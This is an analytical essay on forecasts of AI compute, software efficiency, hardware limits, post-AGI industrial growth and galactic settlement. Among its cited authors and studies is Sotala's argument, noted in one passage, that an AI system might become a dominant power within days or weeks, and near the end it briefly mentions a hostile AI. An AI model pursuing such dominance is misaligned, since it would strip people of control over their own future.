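Software offers the largest gains achievable on Earth, and those gains depend least on physics. Forethought starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for about thirty years. It then assumes that training GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025, will take 10²⁹ operations. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could still improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

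The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of what they hear and see teaches them nothing useful, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

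This calculation uses no law of nature, and nobody has proved a minimum number of operations for learning medicine, as Shannon did for the bits wasted on a noisy channel. The first five orders of magnitude are based on a working example, and the remaining seven on opinion about how much that example could be improved. The estimate also depends on how much computation the brain does, which is uncertain. Using the range that Carlsmith got from counting signals, a lifetime of learning could take from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, which moves the software total up or down by two orders of magnitude.

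Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would use 10²⁹ operations in training, supposing that it would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the general trend is a better check on this assumption. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which makes GPT-4's about 2 × 10²⁵. They also report that the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a leading model released three and a half years after GPT-4 would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations, about a fortieth of what Forethought assumed, and the largest runs would not reach 10²⁹ until 2029.

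With the smaller number, the gap between the model and a person falls from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.4, and the software total falls from 12 to between 10 and 11. This still assumes that the model learns as much as a person does, which is hard to judge because the two learn such different things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists recent results that include a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Very few people could do either. But the systems behind such results have also trained on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they clearly have room to learn more efficiently.

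### The limits of present chips

Epoch AI's limit for conventional chips is much closer to present efficiency than Landauer's. In 2023 its researchers added up the least energy that such chips could lose in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. They estimated a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, some 200 times better than the chips of the time. Forethought's ceiling for irreversible computing is more than 6,000 times higher than Epoch AI's, even though it applies to 8-bit numbers, which need more work. Epoch AI's figure would no longer apply if manufacturers replaced today's transistors with devices that switch differently.

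How soon either limit matters depends on the pace of improvement. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If energy efficiency improved as fast, chips would reach the nearer limit, a factor of 200 away, in 13 years and the farther one, a factor of three million away, in 37. Forecasters can therefore ignore both limits for 2030, but for 2045 they need to judge whether a new kind of chip will arrive.

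This is why Google DeepMind's researchers, having judged in 2025 that the ultimate limits were too distant to affect their timeline, turned to nearer obstacles. Shah and colleagues relied on the same study of large training runs, which examined whether developers could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. It considered four obstacles:

- *Electricity.* The run would need data centre sites drawing 1 to 5 billion watts, which the United States could probably supply.
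- *Chips.* Manufacturers could probably make enough for a run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s.
- *Data.* Text from the internet, together with images, video and other material, would probably be sufficient.
- *Time.* Each training step has to pass through the network's layers in order and back again, and adding chips cannot shorten that sequence indefinitely. The study found that this would not stop a run of the required size.

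The run would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think developers might pay, since wages and other payments for labour make up more than half of the world's economic output and even partial automation would be worth a great deal. They also see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The best chess programs are rated 3643, against 2882 for the strongest human player in history, which gives the program an expected score of 98.8 percent. This evidence covers only chess, but programs have also surpassed people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins.

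Funding may limit the growth of AI computing long before physics does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure they get by multiplying annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for software, then rounding down. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Investment would have to grow almost ten thousandfold over the same period, so annual spending that began at $100 billion would end at more than $900 trillion, about eight times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues allow for the possibility that investment stops growing. The cost of running a given AI task would then still fall at least fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years.

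### Dettmers and Fu

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the physical nature of computing. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let AI models run with less precise numbers. He thinks people who forecast superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that a computer has to move information as well as calculate with it.

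Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the time and energy needed for calculation. Moving data has improved much less, because the time and energy it takes rise steeply with distance. A processor's small, nearby stores of memory are faster than its larger, more distant ones, even though both use the same technology. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says designers could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but they couldn't supply them with data fast enough to keep them in use.

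He argues that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. The next gains, from arranging chips better in racks and data centres, would run out in 2026 or 2027. Each equal step in AI performance requires multiplying the resources used. Developers used to get that increase cheaply from better GPUs, but now have to pay for it. He concluded in December 2025 that AI could keep improving through scaling for one or two more years.

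Dettmers also treats the brain as an obstacle. In an older forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, he wrote that the brain has many orders of magnitude more computing power than any classical computer people will ever be able to design, and that a silicon copy would overheat. In 2015 he had estimated the brain's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second, a million times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain. Whether the brain is far ahead of an H100 or roughly level with it depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. In the later essay Dettmers adds that human brains have reached a physical limit, since a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger ones. That limit applies to bodies but not to data centres, and a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

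Most of the limits Dettmers calls physical are technological in the sense used here. The speed of light makes distant memory slower, but no physical law requires the distance between memory and arithmetic in today's GPUs. The brain keeps its memory in the same synapses that process its signals, so physics permits a very different layout. Dettmers may be right that nobody can manufacture such a layout, and that would be a serious problem for any forecast about the next ten years. He also says the transformer, the network design behind present language models, is close to physically optimal, but he gives no bound from which to calculate how close.

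Dan Fu, who works on the low-level software that runs AI chips, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that even leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that chips answering users' requests often use less than 10 percent. He adds that the models in use in 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show what the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips could do. Together AI employs Fu and sells computing services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though anyone who runs the chips can measure how much of their capacity is used.

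Fu's figures imply that better use of existing chips can yield only limited gains. Going from 20 percent to full use would be a fivefold gain, equal to about eight months of growth at Genewein and colleagues' rate. Going from 5 percent would be a twentyfold gain. Not all of this gain is available, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Low utilisation therefore supports both Fu and Dettmers, since it shows that better programs could get more from existing chips and that the chips' advertised speed was never fully usable.

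The results that Genewein and colleagues list count against Dettmers's suspicion, late in 2025, that AI progress was reaching a plateau. They don't show whether larger training runs or better software produced them, so his claim about scaling could still be right. In the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he and Fu agree on many practical points, including that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are already very useful and that AI's effects will depend on how widely people use it.

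### Thorstad on sustained growth

Someone can accept every order of magnitude in Forethought's total and still reject the idea that AI will advance through them quickly. The philosopher David Thorstad takes this approach in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve themselves so fast that they soon left people far behind.

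In one model that Bostrom proposed, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Some real quantities have seemed to grow this way for a time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity in November 2026. The world has a little over 8 billion people in 2026, and growth is slowing.

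Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because of falling research productivity, which Fisher and Severini also cite. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, his most relevant case, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and manufacturers kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more money and people into research.

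That case also supports the opposite view, because research effort rose fast enough to keep Moore's law going for those 43 years. AI systems that do research could raise that effort even faster, since copying a program is much quicker than training a scientist. It is uncertain whether each improvement in AI would add more research effort than the next one requires. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when obstacles will slow this process, and recommend measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems.

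Thorstad says that advocates of an intelligence explosion need strong evidence for such an unusual kind of growth, and that showing it to be possible is not enough. He does not claim that it is physically impossible. Forethought's headroom estimate can't supply that evidence, because it only shows how far growth could go. Forethought also says that progress might slow down well before any physical limit.

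### Sotala on the limits of prediction

More computing might also stop being useful. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty about the world limits intelligence. To act well, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and many systems are as hard to predict far ahead as the weather.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then keep the forecast useful for only about twenty more days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. A faster computer using the old measurements would extend the forecast even less.

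In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) accepts that such limits are real but argues that people are far from reaching them. Some people already predict much better than others. In Tetlock's tournaments, the superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Sotala also notes that skill develops where the world is regular and people quickly learn whether they were right, as in chess or firefighting. An AI system could practise far more than a person in such fields, but it might be only slightly better than people at forecasting long-range politics.

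This is a good answer to anyone who infers from chaos that AI will stop near human level. Sotala goes further, arguing that an AI system might become a dominant power within days or weeks because nobody has established a meaningful minimum for the time this would take. That leaves the possibility open, but it is not evidence that the process would be fast.

### Why the same physics gives opposite forecasts

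| Source | Constraint considered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Landauer limit, human learning, sunlight | Effective compute could grow by 18 to 32 orders of magnitude if chips as well as software improve |
| Epoch AI | Energy lost in conventional chips | About a 200-fold improvement remains |
| Shah and colleagues | Power, chips, data and training time up to 2030 | AI matching highly skilled adults is plausible by 2030 |
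| Dettmers | Moving data, rising cost of progress | AGI will not happen |
| Fu, according to Together AI | Unused capacity of present chips | Better software can unlock another order of magnitude |
| Thorstad | Falling research productivity | Claims of explosive growth lack support |
| Sotala | Unpredictability of the world | AI could still go well beyond people |

Everyone in the table accepts the second law of thermodynamics and the speed of light. They disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Dettmers assumes silicon chips and networks much like today's, whereas Forethought lets designers change everything except the laws of nature. Dettmers's assumption is safer for a five-year forecast, because factories take years to adopt a new kind of chip. Over fifty years it becomes very risky, as Hoeneisen and Mead's limits on the transistor showed.

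Forecasts also differ in how they convert computing into ability, and physical limits don't determine the conversion. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, 18 more orders of magnitude would make AI a billion billion times more capable, though it is unclear what that would mean. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more compute, the same increase would produce only 18 more steps. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which implies about ten steps over the past decade. The second extreme therefore implies less than twice as much further progress as AI has made since 2016, which could still be enough to transform many kinds of work. Dettmers holds a view close to the second extreme and thinks that even those steps will soon become unaffordable.

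Part of the disagreement is only about how to define AGI. Dettmers says true AGI must be able to do physical work, and he expects robots to remain limited because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. Shah and colleagues explicitly exclude physical tasks from their definition. If AI outperformed nearly every lawyer and programmer in 2030 but could not sew a sleeve onto a shirt, both could say they had been right about AGI.

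Their claims about computing are easier to test. If the chips and data centres of 2028 deliver much more useful computing per dollar and per joule than those of 2026, Dettmers was wrong to say that meaningful hardware gains would end by 2027. If they don't, forecasters will have less reason to expect chips to get much closer to the Landauer limit soon, even though today's chips are six orders of magnitude away from it.

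## Physical limits and growth after human-level AI

Some forecasters think that once AI can do research as well as people, it will transform the physical world within a few years. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a year or two after that point AI systems will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that fly at nearly the speed of light. Her forecast assumes that AI would quickly become far better at research than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The forecast also assumes that enough of this AI could build such technologies in a couple of years, which depends on how hard each one is to build.

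### Epoch AI's proposal

In July 2026, Epoch AI complained that very few people were working out how difficult particular technologies are to develop, and proposed a three-step way to do it.

1. *Choose a technology and define it concretely.* Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials, and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
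2. *State assumptions about the AI.* These might be how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. A simple version assumes that each can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100 chip.
3. *Estimate the time or the resources needed.* The answer is for a workforce of the kind assumed in step 2.

Researchers would then vary the assumptions, for example by making the AI work a hundred times faster, and see how the estimate changes.

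Epoch AI expects some readers to object that people have already done this kind of forecasting, for instance when economists estimated how AI would affect total output. It replies that output is a poor guide to particular technologies, because people in an economy a hundred times larger might or might not have travelled to other stars. Drexler's exploratory engineering comes closer, but it rarely includes assumptions about the AI that would do the work.

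Other readers may think the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. Epoch AI replies that showing a plausible engineering route is easier than giving a date, and cites Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Clarke's satellites as examples. This defends only part of the proposal, because the third step is to estimate how long development would take, which neither man could have calculated from physics. Such an estimate would be a projection because it depends on a stated AI workforce, but forecasters would still have to supply a rate of progress.

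A third objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests analysing weaker AI instead. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This argument is sound, but if the expert-level systems would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, and the analysis would only help to identify which abilities matter.

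### Energy payback as a limit on growth

The only public example that Epoch AI could name is by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he asks how fast a fully automated economy could expand its power supply. He starts from the *energy payback time*, which is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If all of that energy goes into building more of the same system, then

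λ ≤ 1/T

where λ is the growth rate and T is the payback time. The power supply therefore cannot double in less than T × ln 2, or about 0.7T. Present solar panels take about a year to pay back their energy, so an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months.

Most of a solar panel's mass keeps it working outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel only has to last about a year. Binder therefore designed a thin plastic film, with two light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick, that robots would unroll on the ground. He added cables, converters, a 1,000-kilometre transmission line and iron-air batteries for the night. Building all this takes about 0.9 million joules for each watt of average power it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to build in 0.9 million seconds, or about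 ten days.

The second law of thermodynamics also sets a minimum for the energy needed to make each material from what is in the ground and air. If every material took only that minimum, the payback time would be 3.4 days. Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at Oxford, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that technologies are rarely close to thermodynamic limits. Bulk metals are an exception, since the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum. Binder gets most of his improvement over present panels by using less material, not by making each kilogram with less energy.

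The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy they run for decades, so their cost per panel is tiny, but in a fast-growing one most factories are new. Binder's estimates give

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

with λ measured per day. The first term is the energy that goes into the power system itself, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is about 0.054, which means a doubling time of 13 days, and allowing for construction delays raises it to 16. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, doubling would take about a month.

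Nobody has built this system, and Binder designed it with the help of an AI model. The film is not yet in large-scale production, and a catalyst in the batteries has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. Growth at this pace would end quickly. Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with the system would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with 18 terawatts today. Reaching that would take between eight and nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out around 100 terawatts, although he thinks other designs could avoid caesium and seawater could supply iodine.

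Binder concludes that energy would not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but something else might take longer to expand and so limit growth. He names robots and chips as candidates, and says they are harder to analyse from first principles.

### Doubling every year

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the whole economy could grow if robots and computers replaced the workers. Binder started with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that list the equipment each industry owns. He then used a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He found that it could double about once a year, with no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves.

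Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, factories could make their own workforce. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. It would earn back its cost in six weeks.

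The estimated doubling time is not very sensitive to the cost of robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder made robot bodies ten times more expensive and assumed that replacing each worker needs ten times more computing. At present levels of factory use, the modeled economy still doubled in slightly over two years. It would double every 20 months if people reinvested only half of its output. But the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start growing at the maximum rate. Binder estimates that, after full automation, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

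*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* suggests that changes in production methods could later cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of these methods are old. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap.

Input-output tables have a good record on ordinary growth. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But that economy had human workers and was not doubling every year. Average figures for 2017 may be a poor guide to industries that have to expand much faster than they ever have.

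Chips are the most disputed case. In the comments on Part 1, a reader argued that advanced chip production might well be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that it makes up only a small part of the capital needed, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He admitted that his simpler model of the transition might miss a chip shortage because it groups chip production into a broader industry.

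Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair to the calculations, which assume that AI can do all human work. Binder writes in Part 1 that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise found that growth would rise dramatically if machines could carry out all production and so copy themselves.

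Binder argues separately that such growth would happen, because any country that banned the robots would fall behind the others, so "someone would say yes". Like Drexler and Bostrom, he relies on competition to argue that a possible technology would actually be built. Another reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Someone answered that governments might use it in an arms race. That would create the demand, but it is a guess about politics that cannot be tested with input-output tables.

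### Fruit flies and rats

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, describes three stages. AI would first direct human workers, perhaps raising physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work and build more robots, and eventually very small machines would do the same much faster. Forethought estimates that the robots would at first take about a year to double in number. This agrees with Binder's estimate, but the two are not independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two methods.

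Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Based on the records of other industries, it estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on, until the number of robots became infinite after six years. That is impossible, so the forecast has to include a maximum growth rate.

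Forethought bases its maximum growth rate for self-copying machines on animals. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Since these animals have brains and build copies of themselves, Forethought thinks such machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks.

The animals show that complex physical systems can reproduce quickly, but a rat eats food that other organisms have made, and its population can double without anyone doubling the number of farms. An industrial economy would also have to expand its mines and power stations. Binder's solar power calculation includes at least some of those suppliers, so it is better evidence about industry than the animals are. He notes that some algae double in a couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Epoch AI considers the biological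 comparison weak evidence on its own and open to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it.

### How fast factories can make robots

Current robot production suggests a slower start. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was doubling only about every eight years.

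Denain and Rivière supposed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. They compared this scenario with past emergencies. American production of fighter aircraft grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but building that industry took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

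They then looked for the parts and buildings that would run short. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about three million of one common type a year, and each humanoid needs six, so they can supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year. This is a technological limit, and suppliers can raise it by building more gear factories.

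| Humanoid robots per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if gear production expands aggressively |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

These figures are compatible with Binder's, since his model has tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation. But billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million a year it would take a century to build a billion robots. A rapid transformation would therefore need production to keep growing long after 2030. Denain and Rivière assumed that human managers and workers run the factories, and left out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

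### Distant limits and nearer bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries. They consider the objection that physical limits would soon stop such growth, but find that its proponents have not shown convincingly how much growth the limits would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

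The physical limit on energy use is too distant to stop explosive growth from starting. The Earth receives nearly 10,000 times as much power from sunlight as people use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 35 years to reach that limit, or about 18 to reach 1 percent of it, the share that Epoch AI's GATE model allows for computers. Explosive growth could therefore last for a decade or two. For it to continue through the rest of the century, either industry would have to expand into space or output would have to grow much faster than energy use.

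Nearer obstacles could prevent it from starting. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, AI workers can replace human ones and technology otherwise stays the same. Growth is explosive if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of the hardware for one AI worker and s is the share of output that people save and invest. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing, they put c at about $15,000. People would then have to save about 20 percent of output, which is within the normal range for Western countries. But if an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, which is also within Carlsmith's range, people would have to save everything they produced. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the extra cost of robot bodies is unclear too.

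Such a bottleneck may be temporary. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 50% a year, a tenfold shortfall will disappear in less than six years. Binder makes a similar point about tasks that AI can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu name regulation, land, energy and capital as possible obstacles. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would probably require lasting cooperation between governments. Critics who expect such obstacles to constrain growth before physical limits do are therefore probably right about the years just after AI reaches human level. For the claim to hold over several decades, they also have to explain why nobody would remove the obstacles.

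### Settling the reachable universe

*Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, presents the most ambitious design of this kind. They wanted to know how hard it would be for a civilisation to spread to other galaxies, because the easier it is, the stranger it seems that nobody has reached ours.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, robots mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The first collectors supply energy for more mining, so the work speeds up, and the robots take Mercury apart in about 31 years. The collectors then power launchers that send out self-copying probes. Epoch AI recounts that Armstrong and Sandberg based one version of the probe on a 1980s design. The probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99 percent of the speed of light. The expansion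 of the universe puts the rest out of reach, as in Krauss and Starkman's calculation.

The title refers to how long the Sun would take to supply the energy for the launches. The Sun gives off about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 percent of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. With no losses, six hours of sunlight could therefore launch between three and four tonnes towards each of four billion galaxies, so energy would not be the obstacle once the collectors existed.

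The probes are the weakest part of the plan. Nobody has made a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth with engineers to help. Most of the probes would have to fly for billions of years, survive collisions with dust, slow down and then start mining. This would break no known physical law, but the design depends on many untested steps, and a failure at any one of them could stop the whole project. The 31 years are also counted from when people have the necessary robots, so they do not give a calendar date.

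In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky writes that it "appears likely" that people will eventually be able to spread throughout the galaxy. Even if they can, whether they do so depends on what they or their machines want at the time.

### Counting future lives

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used possibilities like these in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) to estimate how many people might live in the future. They multiplied the number of lives a place could support in a century by the number of centuries it could support them. Three of their six scenarios show how widely the results vary.

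| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species survives | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way, with minds that run on computers | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Nobody obtained 10⁴⁵ by extending a graph of past population, so Masrani's complaint about extrapolated trends does not apply to this table. Physics does not rule out the figure either. The stars of the Milky Way give off very roughly 10³⁷ watts. If each mind used 20 watts, as a human brain does, and lived for a century, 10³⁴ minds alive at once would need about 2 percent of that power. The 10¹¹ centuries equal ten trillion years, roughly how long the smallest stars will shine.

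But these figures are capacities. To get an expected number of lives, a forecaster has to multiply each scenario's capacity by its probability and add up the results. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. The largest scenario would supply that many by itself if its probability were only 10⁻²¹. If its probability were 10⁻³⁰, it would contribute a billion times fewer, and no one could tell from a forecasting record which probability is closer to correct.

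A defender can answer that 10⁻²¹ is absurdly small, because a probability that low would require something like seven independent obstacles, each with a 99.9 percent chance of preventing the settlement of the galaxy. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether people could build the ships, but not to doubts about how long their civilisation would last. With a constant extinction risk of one in a thousand per century, a civilisation would survive for a thousand centuries on average. Its chance of lasting 10¹¹ centuries would be a decimal point followed by more than 40 million zeros. The largest figure therefore matters only if the risk eventually falls almost to zero. Living around many stars would protect people from a disaster on one planet, but not necessarily from a war or a hostile AI that could travel between the stars as easily as they do.
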